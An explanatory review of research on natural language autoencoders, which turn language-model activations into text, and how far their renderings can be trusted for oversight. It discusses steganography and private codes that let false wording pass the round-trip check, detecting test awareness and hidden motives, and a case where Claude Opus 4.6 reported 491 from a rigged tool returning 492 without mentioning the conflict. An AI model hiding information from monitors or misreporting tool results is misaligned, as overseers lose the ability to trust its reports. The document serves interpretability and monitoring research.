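The verbalizer has no correct answer to copy, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several candidate renderings of the same activation, and a candidate earns a higher reward when the reconstructor's error on it is lower. If four candidates lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the update makes wording like the first more likely and wording like the last less likely. Both models learn from the same batch of activations, but the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer. Over many steps, each model still adapts to the other.

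This training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from how it wrote at the start, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the penalty keeps the renderings fluent, but writing quality still declined during training. This may be partly because they base the reward on the logarithm of the error. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE. Two NLAs with equal scores can therefore differ considerably in how readable their renderings are.

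### Why training starts from summaries

An unmodified copy of the studied model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token, because it was not trained on such inputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, save the activation of the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

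One of these texts was about a political purge in Korea in 1519 and stopped in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's answer listed the need to complete the title, the formal style of a historical chronicle and the expected account of a cabinet meeting. Claude saw only the text, not the activation, so it was guessing what the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

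In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE was rising. The two models can learn to use almost any code, and ordinary English has no advantage unless they start with it. Readability therefore comes from the warm start and the penalty for drifting, not from the round trip. The style of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, persisted through the rest of training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that even a warm start on implausible statements led to nearly the same reconstruction accuracy.

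### How high the scores are

The warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of steps added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Another developer, ceselder, reports similar scores in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, with the FVE rising from 0.53 to about 0.78 in 800 steps.

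Variance measures how much activations differ, regardless of how much the differences matter, so an FVE of 0.8 does not mean that the renderings contain 80% of the meaning. If a model's suspicion of a test accounted for 1% of the variance, the renderings could leave it out and lower the FVE by only about 0.01.

A verbalizer can also earn part of the score by quoting the text the model read, without interpreting the activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of that text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. An NLA whose verbalizer received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens scored about 0.8. Its renderings repeated a run of 11.2 tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. Most of the 0.8 could therefore have come from quotation, although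 Bazzani and Mossing saw no sign in their other tests that this had become a major problem.

### Five tests with known answers

To see whether renderings become more informative as the FVE rises, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew something the activation should contain. In one, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square always marks the correct answer or always marks a wrong one, and the rendering should make clear which. Other tests concern traits of the user, such as occupation, and the reasons for a model's answer.

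Performance improved during training on all five tests for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On the Classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so it already had most of its ability after the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the chosen activation may lack the remaining information, that the information may be hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for the two smaller models but did best on four of the five tests. Although the models differ in other ways, this result is a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by FVE.

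These tests can't show that a rendering adds anything to the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all of them.

Bazzani and Mossing designed harder tasks for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, asking it to judge a blog author's age, the period of a book excerpt and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read renderings of its own activations than when it read the text. The clues were in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 used them much better than Qwen did, so this is consistent with Denamganaï's rule that an activation can't contain more information about a text than the text does. The result also means that renderings can bring out information that a model has picked up but doesn't report when asked.

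Their results also show that an NLA can become less useful for some tasks as its FVE rises. They trained 12 NLAs for 500 steps each. In the first 100 steps, scores improved on every test. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but scores fell for dating book excerpts and for describing how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem without writing out its steps. Recovery of secret words kept improving for most of the training, and scores on two other tests stayed flat. Bazzani and Mossing think longer training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction. A developer who chose the version with the highest FVE would then get a worse tool for some purposes.

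### Rewording the rendering

A verbalizer could also hide information for its reconstructor in ordinary-looking text, for example in the first letters of its sentences. This is called steganography. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it by rewriting renderings before passing them to the reconstructor. If a rewrite keeps the meaning but the FVE falls sharply, something other than the meaning must have carried the information.

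Reordering the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Making the rendering coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other lowered FVE much more, as did cutting the rendering to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected these larger drops, because both rewrites remove content.

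That explanation is reasonable, but the result for coherence is still odd. The reconstructor did better with both contradictory claims in the text, even though at least one of them had to be false. Perhaps the contradiction conveyed that the model was undecided, or a false claim could have carried a useful hint about the topic. The FVE doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The small losses are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, word order or spelling, since such codes would not survive translation into French. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a similar result with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the words that carried the content. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of a rendering, not its phrasing.

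Denamganaï proved that swapping meanings would leave the score unchanged, and a code based on such swaps could also survive all these rewrites. If a verbalizer and its reconstructor used "dog" for activations about cats, the French version would contain "chien", and the reconstructor could still return an activation about cats. Dingeto found private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstruction depends on, in small models trained on artificial texts. Rewording also can't reveal an ordinary false statement, because an accurate paraphrase of it is also false.

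### An independent version with weaker results

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed nearly the same method, called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. Chalnev worked with Qwen3-8B on a much smaller scale and was more critical of the renderings, which usually had the right topic but the wrong details. For a problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, for instance, one rendering described Sarah giving away marbles.

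Chalnev took 1,000 activations, put each one into words, rebuilt it from the text and looked for the closest original. The closest original was the right one 95.7% of the time. The main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* is that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still explain it wrongly. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which an inaccurate text can supply. For example, "Sarah gives away marbles" identifies the activation about Alice's apples if no other activation in the set concerns someone giving things away.

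Chalnev also compared the renderings with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one fact directly from an activation. On yes-or-no questions about a text, where guessing would be right half the time, the probes always did better than a language model that had only the rendering. The probes were right about sentiment 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the language model. For the language of the text, the figures were 99.5% and 50.7%. Training on texts in several languages raised the 50.7% to 78.5%.

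The verbalizer did worse on arithmetic. When Qwen had read a multiplication such as "4 * 7 =", the rendering never contained the correct two-digit answer in 50 attempts. A probe found the first digit every time, so the activation contained part of the answer, which the verbalizer failed to report.

Chalnev's reconstruction score was a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is not comparable to an FVE of 0.8. For two vectors of length 1,

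‖h − ĥ‖² = 2(1 − cos),

so a cosine of 0.8 means a squared error of 0.4. If the average activation is zero, the denominator of the FVE is 1 and the FVE is 0.6. If all activations point partly the same way, so that the average has a squared length of 0.5, the denominator is also 0.5 and the FVE is only 0.2.

### More input, and differences between activations

Bazzani and Mossing later gave the verbalizer one token's activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of earlier tokens' activations, while the reconstructor still had to rebuild a single layer's activation. In a short final phase of training, they also had a language model reward claims that were true of the text and penalize false ones. The version with both changes did better than a standard NLA on most of their tests. When they used the extra reward throughout training, the renderings became vague and hedged.

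Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave existing verbalizers vectors that no text had produced. They took the activations for three words, such as "king", "man" and "woman", and calculated

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman).

If directions in the activations correspond to meanings, taking the activation for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" should give something close to the activation for "queen". Across four models and about 30,000 such combinations, the renderings named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one. Even when the verbalizer never mentioned the expected word for the third word's activation alone, it did so for the combination 77% to 82% of the time. The verbalizer had no transcript of a combined vector to quote, so this is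 some of the best evidence that verbalizers respond to a vector's content. The evidence applies to single words, and a plan or a suspicion may not combine as neatly.

The same arithmetic can show what extra training has changed in a model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's activation for the same token, then rendered the difference as text. For most of the models trained to conceal a secret word, some of these renderings included the word. The best results often came from tokens before the user's message, so the altered model did not have to write anything. Some words, such as "book", appeared in the renderings whatever the secret was, and would have looked like successes without a comparison across models.

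Further training on differences raised the share of renderings that named the secret from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, on models left out of that training. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The reward included a bonus for naming the right word, so the round trip alone doesn't account for the gain.

Broader changes were harder to describe. Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined models that had learned to misbehave widely after narrow training, for example on risky financial advice. A language model graded each method's description of the change from 1 to 5. Renderings averaged 2.67, activation oracles 3.18, and an older method that needs no training 3.55, while an agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. Many renderings opened with a label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned the financial advice only in passing. Because the labels appeared in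 nearly all the renderings, the grader treated the format as the main finding.

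## Can a false text pass the round-trip check?

Yes, a verbalizer can use words in the wrong sense and keep its round-trip score, as long as the reconstructor reads them in the same wrong sense. Denamganaï proved this for every score that depends only on the original and rebuilt activations. The proof doesn't show how often trained NLAs do this. In experiments on small models, renderings with mostly false claims have scored well, usually for reasons other than a systematic swap of meanings.

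### Swapping "angry" and "calm"

A hypothetical NLA handles only two activations, one from a conversation with an angry user and one from a conversation with a calm user. The table compares its original pair of models with a second pair that swaps the words "angry" and "calm".

| User | h | Text from the original pair | Text from the swapped pair | ĥ from either pair | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
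| Angry | (1, 0) | "The user is angry" | "The user is calm" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| Calm | (−1, 0) | "The user is calm" | "The user is angry" | (−0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 |

The swapped reconstructor switches the two words back and then does what the original did, so both pairs return the same vectors. The average activation is (0, 0), at a squared distance of 1 from each original activation. Both pairs therefore have an FVE of 1 − 0.08/1 = 0.92. But someone who reads the text as ordinary English is right about both users with the original pair and wrong about both with the swapped pair.

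The general result covers any consistent relabelling. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ a rule that replaces every possible text with another. The relabelled verbalizer writes σ(V(h)), and the relabelled reconstructor applies the reverse rule σ⁻¹ before reading. Denamganaï's proposition is that

J(σ ∘ V, R ∘ σ⁻¹) = J(V, R),

where J is the round-trip score and ∘ means applying the right-hand step first. The proof takes one line, because σ⁻¹ cancels σ:

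(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ (σ⁻¹ ∘ σ) ∘ V = R ∘ V.

The proposition assumes that the rule is reversible. If the rule turned both "angry" and "calm" into "emotional", the reconstructor could not recover the original word, and the score would fall. The proposition also assumes that the score depends on the two models only through the complete trip from activation to rebuilt activation. The FVE, the average cosine similarity and Chalnev's test, which looked for the closest match among 1,000 activations, all meet this second assumption. The proof holds for models of any size and for any score, so even an FVE of 1 would not guarantee that the text is true.

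A companion proposition describes the effect on the reader. Let J_M be a reader M's success at telling true descriptions from false ones with the help of the renderings. Then

J_M(σ ∘ V) = J_{M∘σ}(V).

Relabelling the text therefore has the same effect as keeping the text and changing the reader's dictionary. If the relabelling were chosen at random, the reader would do no better on average than with a text about something else.

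Both propositions compare relabelled versions of a single NLA. Denamganaï points out that high scores and accurate text could still tend to occur together among the NLAs that training produces. Training starts from English summaries and penalizes drift from them, so it would penalize a verbalizer that began to swap "angry" and "calm". But the FVE does not include this penalty and would not reveal a swap that happened anyway.

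### Starting from false descriptions

Denamganaï cites an experiment in which poor renderings received a high score. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm start. The normal one started from Claude's usual descriptions. For the other, they told Claude to write descriptions in which every statement was false but related to the text.

One text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile pictures and stopped at the word "wheat". In its false description, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages and that the text was starting a list of grains, with "barley" next. Claude still quoted the last word correctly, as it did for almost every text.

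At first, a reconstructor trained on these descriptions reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on the normal descriptions. Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor together then closed nearly all of the gap.

To see whether the renderings had become more accurate, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 divide the renderings of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1. They called claims that fit the text "plausible".

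| Warm start | Plausible claims before joint training | Plausible claims after it | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False descriptions | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

After training, 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible, which lowered its FVE by only 0.02. But 92.4% of the normal NLA's claims were implausible too. Its share of plausible claims had fallen from 21% to 7.6% during training. This fall is perhaps the more worrying result, because the normal NLA had an ordinary warm start and its reconstruction was improving.

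Denamganaï notes that the second NLA is not a relabelled version of the first, so the proof does not explain its score. A few correct details may be enough to produce that score. Renderings usually end with a paragraph about the last token, and even the false descriptions tended to quote that token correctly. When the researchers trained an NLA on that paragraph alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

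The false claims could also vary predictably with the topic. If Claude invents different things about craft workshops than about football, a reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from what Claude invented. The text would then carry information about the activation even though every sentence in it was false.

### What training strips out

Joint training does remove some false statements. In another test, the same researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to all of Claude's descriptions. After the warm start, the verbalizer included that sentence in every rendering. Joint training removed it from all renderings within the first 100 of 780 steps.

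In a harder version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing an unfinished list to the city's merchant networks. Carthage was still mentioned in 9% of the renderings after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end, two renderings out of 1,000 named the city, and neither expressed any fondness for it.

The researchers attribute this to limited space. A rendering could be at most 150 tokens long, and a sentence that appears in every rendering doesn't help the reconstructor work out which activation to rebuild. The verbalizer scores better by using those tokens for words that vary with the activation.

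This pressure acts against text that doesn't help the reconstructor, whether or not the text is false. A false statement that appears only with certain activations does help, so training doesn't discourage it. Suppose a warm start taught a verbalizer to report deception whenever the conversation was about finance. The report would help the reconstructor identify the topic, so it might well survive training, and the model would seem to an auditor to be lying about money.

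### Changing one claim at a time

A more direct way to find out which claims the score depends on is to change them one by one. Dingeto did this with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the score

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − f) / (1 − f),

where f is the average cosine between a rebuilt activation and an unrelated one. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The NLA's renderings of web text scored 0.84.

A language model edited each rendering so that one specific claim became false to the original wording and everything else stayed the same. If z is the rendering and z′ the edited version, the drop in score is

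Δ = r(z) − r(z′).

A claim is grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. Suppose that changing "a soup recipe" to "a bread recipe" lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.83. With a threshold of 0.05, "soup" is not a grounded claim, because the reconstructor returns nearly the same activation for either word.

Dingeto tested 1,517 claims this way. At a threshold of 0.05, 2.1% of them (about 32) were grounded. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

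These figures depend on each edit changing exactly one claim. One language model that Dingeto tried did this only 68.4% of the time. Its faulty edits mostly rewrote the surrounding text too, which made grounded claims look about seven times as common. The final audit used a different model, which got 99.3% of its edits right.

Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound, because the reconstruction responds only weakly even to information that is in the activation. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, the score identified the topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be 2.1% / 0.28 = 7.5%. This is only a rough estimate, because the control worked differently from the audit. The audit could also miss a fact that a rendering mentions twice, because the reconstructor could still use the unedited mention.

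An ungrounded claim can be true, but in a related test, about 75% of the claims in a randomly chosen rendering were false. When a judge picked the most truthful of five renderings, 69% were still false.

True text can also score poorly on the check. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the text that the model had read, the score was 0.27, compared with 0.84 for the renderings. The reconstructor was trained on text in the style of renderings, which explains part of the difference but, in Dingeto's judgement, not most of it.

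### Missing from the activation, or miscoded

A rendering may get a detail wrong because the activation doesn't contain it, so the verbalizer can only guess. In other cases the activation contains the detail, but the verbalizer omits it or words it misleadingly. A better verbalizer could fix the misleading wording but couldn't recover a detail the activation lacks.

In the released NLA, missing details seem to be the main problem. Dingeto trained probes to extract facts from single activations. The probes scored about 6% on specific facts and 18% on the general subject, where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. They could detect only linear patterns, so the activations might contain more than the probes found. The details could also be in the activations of earlier tokens, which later layers can still use.

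The missing details were slightly easier to find in later layers. For 316 false claims, Dingeto used the logit lens to look for the correct word. It was among the 50 most likely words 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads, and 10.1% of the time near the end of the model. Most of the missing details did not appear at any layer.

To study miscoding, Dingeto built a sandbox in which the correct description is always known. Small models learned to continue stories made from a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto saved the activation after the story had mentioned the name, place and object but before the activity and the ending, so the activation cannot contain the activity or the ending.

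In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The rendering puts her at a market with a mirror, and later she paints and finds a shell. It still scored 0.94. The table gives the result of changing each word, with a threshold of 0.05.

| Word in the rendering | Correct word | Drop in score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true but not grounded |
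| market | forest | 0.10 | false but grounded |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 | false but grounded |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 | false but grounded |
| shell | bead | 0.00 | false and not grounded |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and barely on the true one. "Paint" is the most revealing, because the activation holds no information about what Mia will do next. The two models must be using the word to convey something else. In the angry/calm example, the swapped pair's "calm" is also false but grounded, because changing it to "angry" would ruin the reconstruction.

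Dingeto found false but grounded wording in all five standard runs, three with stories like Mia's and two with stories set in a marketplace. Where this wording occurred, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. In the marketplace runs, verbalizers also left out facts that were present in the activations. Probes could read some of these facts 55% to 72% of the time, but the renderings stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

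### Exchanging the reconstructor

False but grounded wording is a private code if only the verbalizer's own reconstructor can decode it. An independent reconstructor can expose the code because it never learned to decode it. In the angry/calm example, this reconstructor would decode "calm" in the ordinary sense and return (−0.96, 0.28) for the angry user. The squared error would rise from 0.08 to 1.96² + 0.28² = 3.92, and the FVE would fall from 0.92 to −2.92.

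Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor for the sandbox without showing it any of the audited pair's renderings. The grounded share fell from 53–89% to 8–23% for the kinds of words that had carried codes. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not just due to a weaker reconstructor. Another reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave almost the same results.

This test requires a reconstructor that has learned what the words ordinarily mean. The sandbox can supply correct descriptions to teach it, but nobody has them for a real model's activations. Two reconstructors that start from the same Claude summaries could share a mistake, and swapping one for the other would not reveal it.

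Denamganaï tried the exchange on the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each reconstructor read both sets of renderings and used them to tell a true description of a conversation from slightly altered ones. Denamganaï scored their choices from 0 (the rendering didn't help) to 100 (perfect accuracy).

On Qwen's renderings, the two reconstructors scored within a point of each other, so there was no sign of a private code. On Gemma's renderings, Gemma's own reconstructor scored 12 points higher than Qwen's, which suggests that Gemma's renderer and reconstructor share some conventions that another model's reconstructor doesn't recover. But when Denamganaï reworded the true descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor scored 18 points lower than Qwen's. Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal.

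A separate test on 60 of Qwen's renderings did find that wording had a small effect. Denamganaï measured how far each change to the text turned the rebuilt activation, compared with substituting an unrelated rendering. Rewording by an outside model typically had 2% of the effect of that substitution, and shuffling the words had 15%. However, 5% of the rewordings had more than a quarter of the effect, even though a language model had judged that they kept the meaning, and nothing in the text showed which ones they were.

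Denamganaï also cites a comparison in which one model's reconstructor read renderings written for another model. The renderings remained usable, but performance fell by the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from joint training. Some of this loss may come from private conventions, and some from real differences between the models.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

A text can single out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, even if every word has its ordinary meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* illustrates this with a two-part rendering. One part lists words that the activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other is a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

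If the list of words is all the reconstructor needs, deleting the claim about bad news leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. If they hardly changed it, the false account would score about as well as the true one.

The paper contrasts this with an intervention, in which researchers change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as their account predicts. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers thought the model represented Texas internally before it answered "Austin". They replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement should not have had that effect if the features had played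 no part in choosing the capital.

"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor needed only the idea of Texas, the two phrases would score equally. The paper compares this to the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents that thing. It says the example is idealized, since a real activation contains much more than the idea of Texas and the two phrases would not give identical reconstructions.

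One experiment seems to count against this argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a rendering of an activation from a model that was writing a couplet and changed the planned rhyme word from "rabbit" to "mouse". They rebuilt an activation from each version and used the difference between the two to alter the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so changing the planned word in the text affected the reconstruction.

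The paper replies that the word led the reconstructor to a particular region of the activation space. The evidence that this region was related to planning a rhyme came from the model's output. A word that described the region wrongly but still led the reconstructor to it would have received the same high round-trip score.

The same gap affects claims that a model is aware of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that renderings mentioned this awareness less often when prompts were more realistic. This shows that something in the activations responds to the difference between tests and real use. It could be a belief that a test is under way, or a record that the prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark. Making the prompt more realistic would change all of these in the same way.

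According to the paper, Anthropic's advice to confirm renderings by other methods works best for ordinary behaviour, where researchers can often find independent evidence but least need it. When a rendering describes a hidden motive in a deployed model, they may have nothing to compare it with.

The argument shows that the score can't certify an account of what an activation does, not that such accounts are usually false. If an activation contains information about a plan, a reconstructor that reads English in the ordinary way should do better with a correct account of the plan than with a wrong one. Experiments are needed to find out how often true claims have this advantage.

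### Do true claims help more than false ones?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from renderings and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports that removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones. The score therefore partly reflects whether claims are true. But the results were noisy, and the reconstructor was only a weak check on any individual claim.

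False claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated false claims. A reconstructor that responded only to the topic would produce the same ranking, because true claims tend to be closest to the topic. The rate of confabulation stayed flat as training continued, but it should have fallen if the training reliably favoured true claims.

All the removed claims were about the text the model had read, so the result doesn't show whether a true statement about the model's intentions would help more than a false one.

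Dingeto tried to strengthen the incentive by rewarding a verbalizer directly for grounded claims. The reward went up, but the claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences in ways that raised the reward.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Dingeto's clearest private codes appeared in 8-layer models trained on template stories. In Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, 48% of the words a verbalizer stated were grounded at a 0.02 threshold, but only 6% were true. Dingeto measured this with the verbalizer's own reconstructor, so it is less certain that these words were private codes.

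Larger NLAs seem to write better renderings. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of the claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about other details. For the Qwen2.5-7B NLA with the normal warm start, 7.6% of all claims were plausible, although the two evaluations may not have been equally strict. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the Qwen NLA (0.61 compared with 0.70).

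Using a larger model does not remove the problem. Denamganaï cites an evaluation on Qwen3.6-27B in which nearly every NLA rendering contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

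## Can a reader of the text tell what is true of the message?

A reader can usually tell from a rendering what a conversation was about, but not which of the rendering's specific claims are true. The evidence is best for claims about the transcript, because anyone can check them. Claims about a model's plans and suspicions matter more for oversight, and researchers have tested them mostly by changing the prompt or the model and seeing whether the renderings change as expected.

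### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted claims from the verbalizer's output that the text could confirm or refute, and judged whether each was true and how specific it was. For a text about Korean historical records, "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a claim about the theme, a claim that the text mentions a man called Jungjong names an entity, and an alleged quotation is a detail. The texts supported claims about themes more often than claims about specific details.

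Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. One rendering, for example, named a particular Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. A reader can therefore trust general claims more than specific ones, but the claims that matter for oversight are often specific. An overseer may need to know that the model will leave out the password check, not just that it is writing a login page.

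A reader can also check whether a claim recurs across renderings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rendered the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the earlier renderings. Claims that recurred were more often true. A detail the verbalizer made up for one token is unlikely to recur by chance at the next. But the same verbalizer wrote all ten renderings, so checking for repetition won't catch a mistake it makes every time.

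Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this clue when Opus 4.6 misreported the output of a calculation tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The renderings referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not been planning to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's internal features confirmed that Opus had worked out its own answer before calling the tool and relied on it more than on the tool's. This supports the renderings' account of the arithmetic, but it doesn't establish what the reference to deception meant.

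### Picking the true account from a line-up

A mostly false rendering can still contain the one fact that a reader needs, so its share of true claims doesn't show how useful it is. Denamganaï therefore measured whether renderings help a reader pick the true account of a conversation from among similar false ones.

The test used real conversations between people and chatbots, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then changed one or two claims in each account to produce up to eight false versions. For example, it changed a "reality-shifting adventure" to a "time-traveling adventure". Denamganaï kept a false version only if its new words were absent from the transcript and a judge given the transcript preferred the true account regardless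 of which came first.

A second language model, the judge, then read one rendering from near the end of the conversation and picked the account it thought the rendering supported. The score is the share of false accounts that the true one beats, with ties counting as half. A correct pick scores 1. If the judge picks one of eight false accounts, the true account loses to that one and ties with the other seven, for a score of 3.5/8 ≈ 0.44. Random guessing averages 0.5.

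A judge might also spot the true account without any evidence, because the edits can leave traces in the wording. Denamganaï measured this by repeating the test with a rendering from a different conversation. If A is the score with the right rendering and F the score with the wrong one, the gain is

gain = (A − F) / (1 − F).

A gain of 0 means the right rendering did not help, and a gain of 1 means it led to a perfect score. For Qwen, A was 0.615 and F was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12%. In a full line-up of nine accounts, those scores would mean the judge picked the true account about 32% of the time with the right rendering and 22% with the wrong one.

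In an easier version, the false accounts were descriptions of other conversations. The table gives the judge's gain on both tasks.

| What the judge read | Finding the right conversation | Rejecting altered accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 95% | 99.7% |
| NLA rendering, Qwen | 73% | 12% |
| NLA rendering, Gemma | 77% | 26% |
| Activation oracle, Gemma, same layer as the NLA | 60% | 19% |
| Activation oracle, Gemma, its usual layer | 47% | 8% |
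| Logit lens, Qwen | 6% | 2% |
| Logit lens, Gemma | 21% | 7% |

The renderings worked well for identifying a conversation but poorly for separating true statements about it from false ones. When Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, the gains from renderings stayed at about 12% and 25%, while the gain from the transcript fell to 92%. The judge's score rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï added the made-up word "zorblax" to both the rendering and the true account, which shows that the judge was not ignoring the renderings.

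Denamganaï attributes the failure to an NLA's training, which never requires a rendering to rule anything out. The verbalizer is rewarded for helping to rebuild one activation, and two accounts that differ in a single word may lead to nearly the same reconstruction. Private codes are not the main reason, because both NLAs failed and only Gemma's showed signs of a code.

The verbalizer may not be responsible for the whole gap, though. A probe used to estimate a numerical summary of the transcript directly from the activation had a gain of only 17%, and 5% on the reworded accounts, whereas a perfect copy of that summary would have given 81% and 60%. Much of the detail may therefore be missing from the activation, as Dingeto also found, or stored in a form that a simple probe can't recover. Denamganaï gave the judge one rendering per conversation, and renderings of many tokens might contain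 more detail.

The near-perfect result for the transcript is partly due to how the test was made, because a judge with the transcript had already helped to choose the false accounts. A rendering of the wrong conversation may also actively mislead, which would lower F and make the gain from the right rendering look too large.

The oracle's result applies to one generic use. Denamganaï asked it to "Describe this text", a request not among its training questions, and never showed it the accounts. Asking it about each account directly might work better.

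The oracle and the NLA also described the same Gemma activations very differently. The NLA's renderings didn't support 71% of the concepts in the oracle's answers, and the oracle's answers didn't support 84% of the concepts in the renderings. In the first cases Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described the conversation and the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply. Both descriptions could be right, so a reader can't treat a lack of agreement as proof of an error.

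### Tests that a reader of the transcript could pass

A reader who has the transcript doesn't need a rendering to check claims that the transcript settles, but many tests of verbalizers use such claims. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined standard benchmarks in which a verbalizer has to extract facts from an activation. A language model given only the input text did as well as the verbalizers or better, so a high score on these benchmarks isn't evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the text.

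A verbalizer can also answer from its own knowledge. Suppose an activation comes from a sentence about Marie Curie, and someone asks the verbalizer where the person was born. If the verbalizer recognizes Curie, it can answer "Warsaw" even if the model under study never learned this. Denamganaï writes that Li and colleagues found that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the studied model's. Li and colleagues also describe a way to check for a related shortcut. A separate model rebuilds the input text from the activation, and another model answers the questions from the rebuilt text. If those answers are as good as the verbalizer's, the verbalizer may have described only the input.

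Blank and colleagues developed WorkspaceBench, an evaluation that Denamganaï discusses, to get closer to the model's own processing. They tested whether renderings name the intermediate steps of a computation, which they call the contents of the model's "global workspace". For the prompt "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is", the answer is "Fe" and the intermediate step is "iron". The benchmark keeps a question only if the model usually answers it correctly without written reasoning and neither the prompt nor the answer names the intermediate step.

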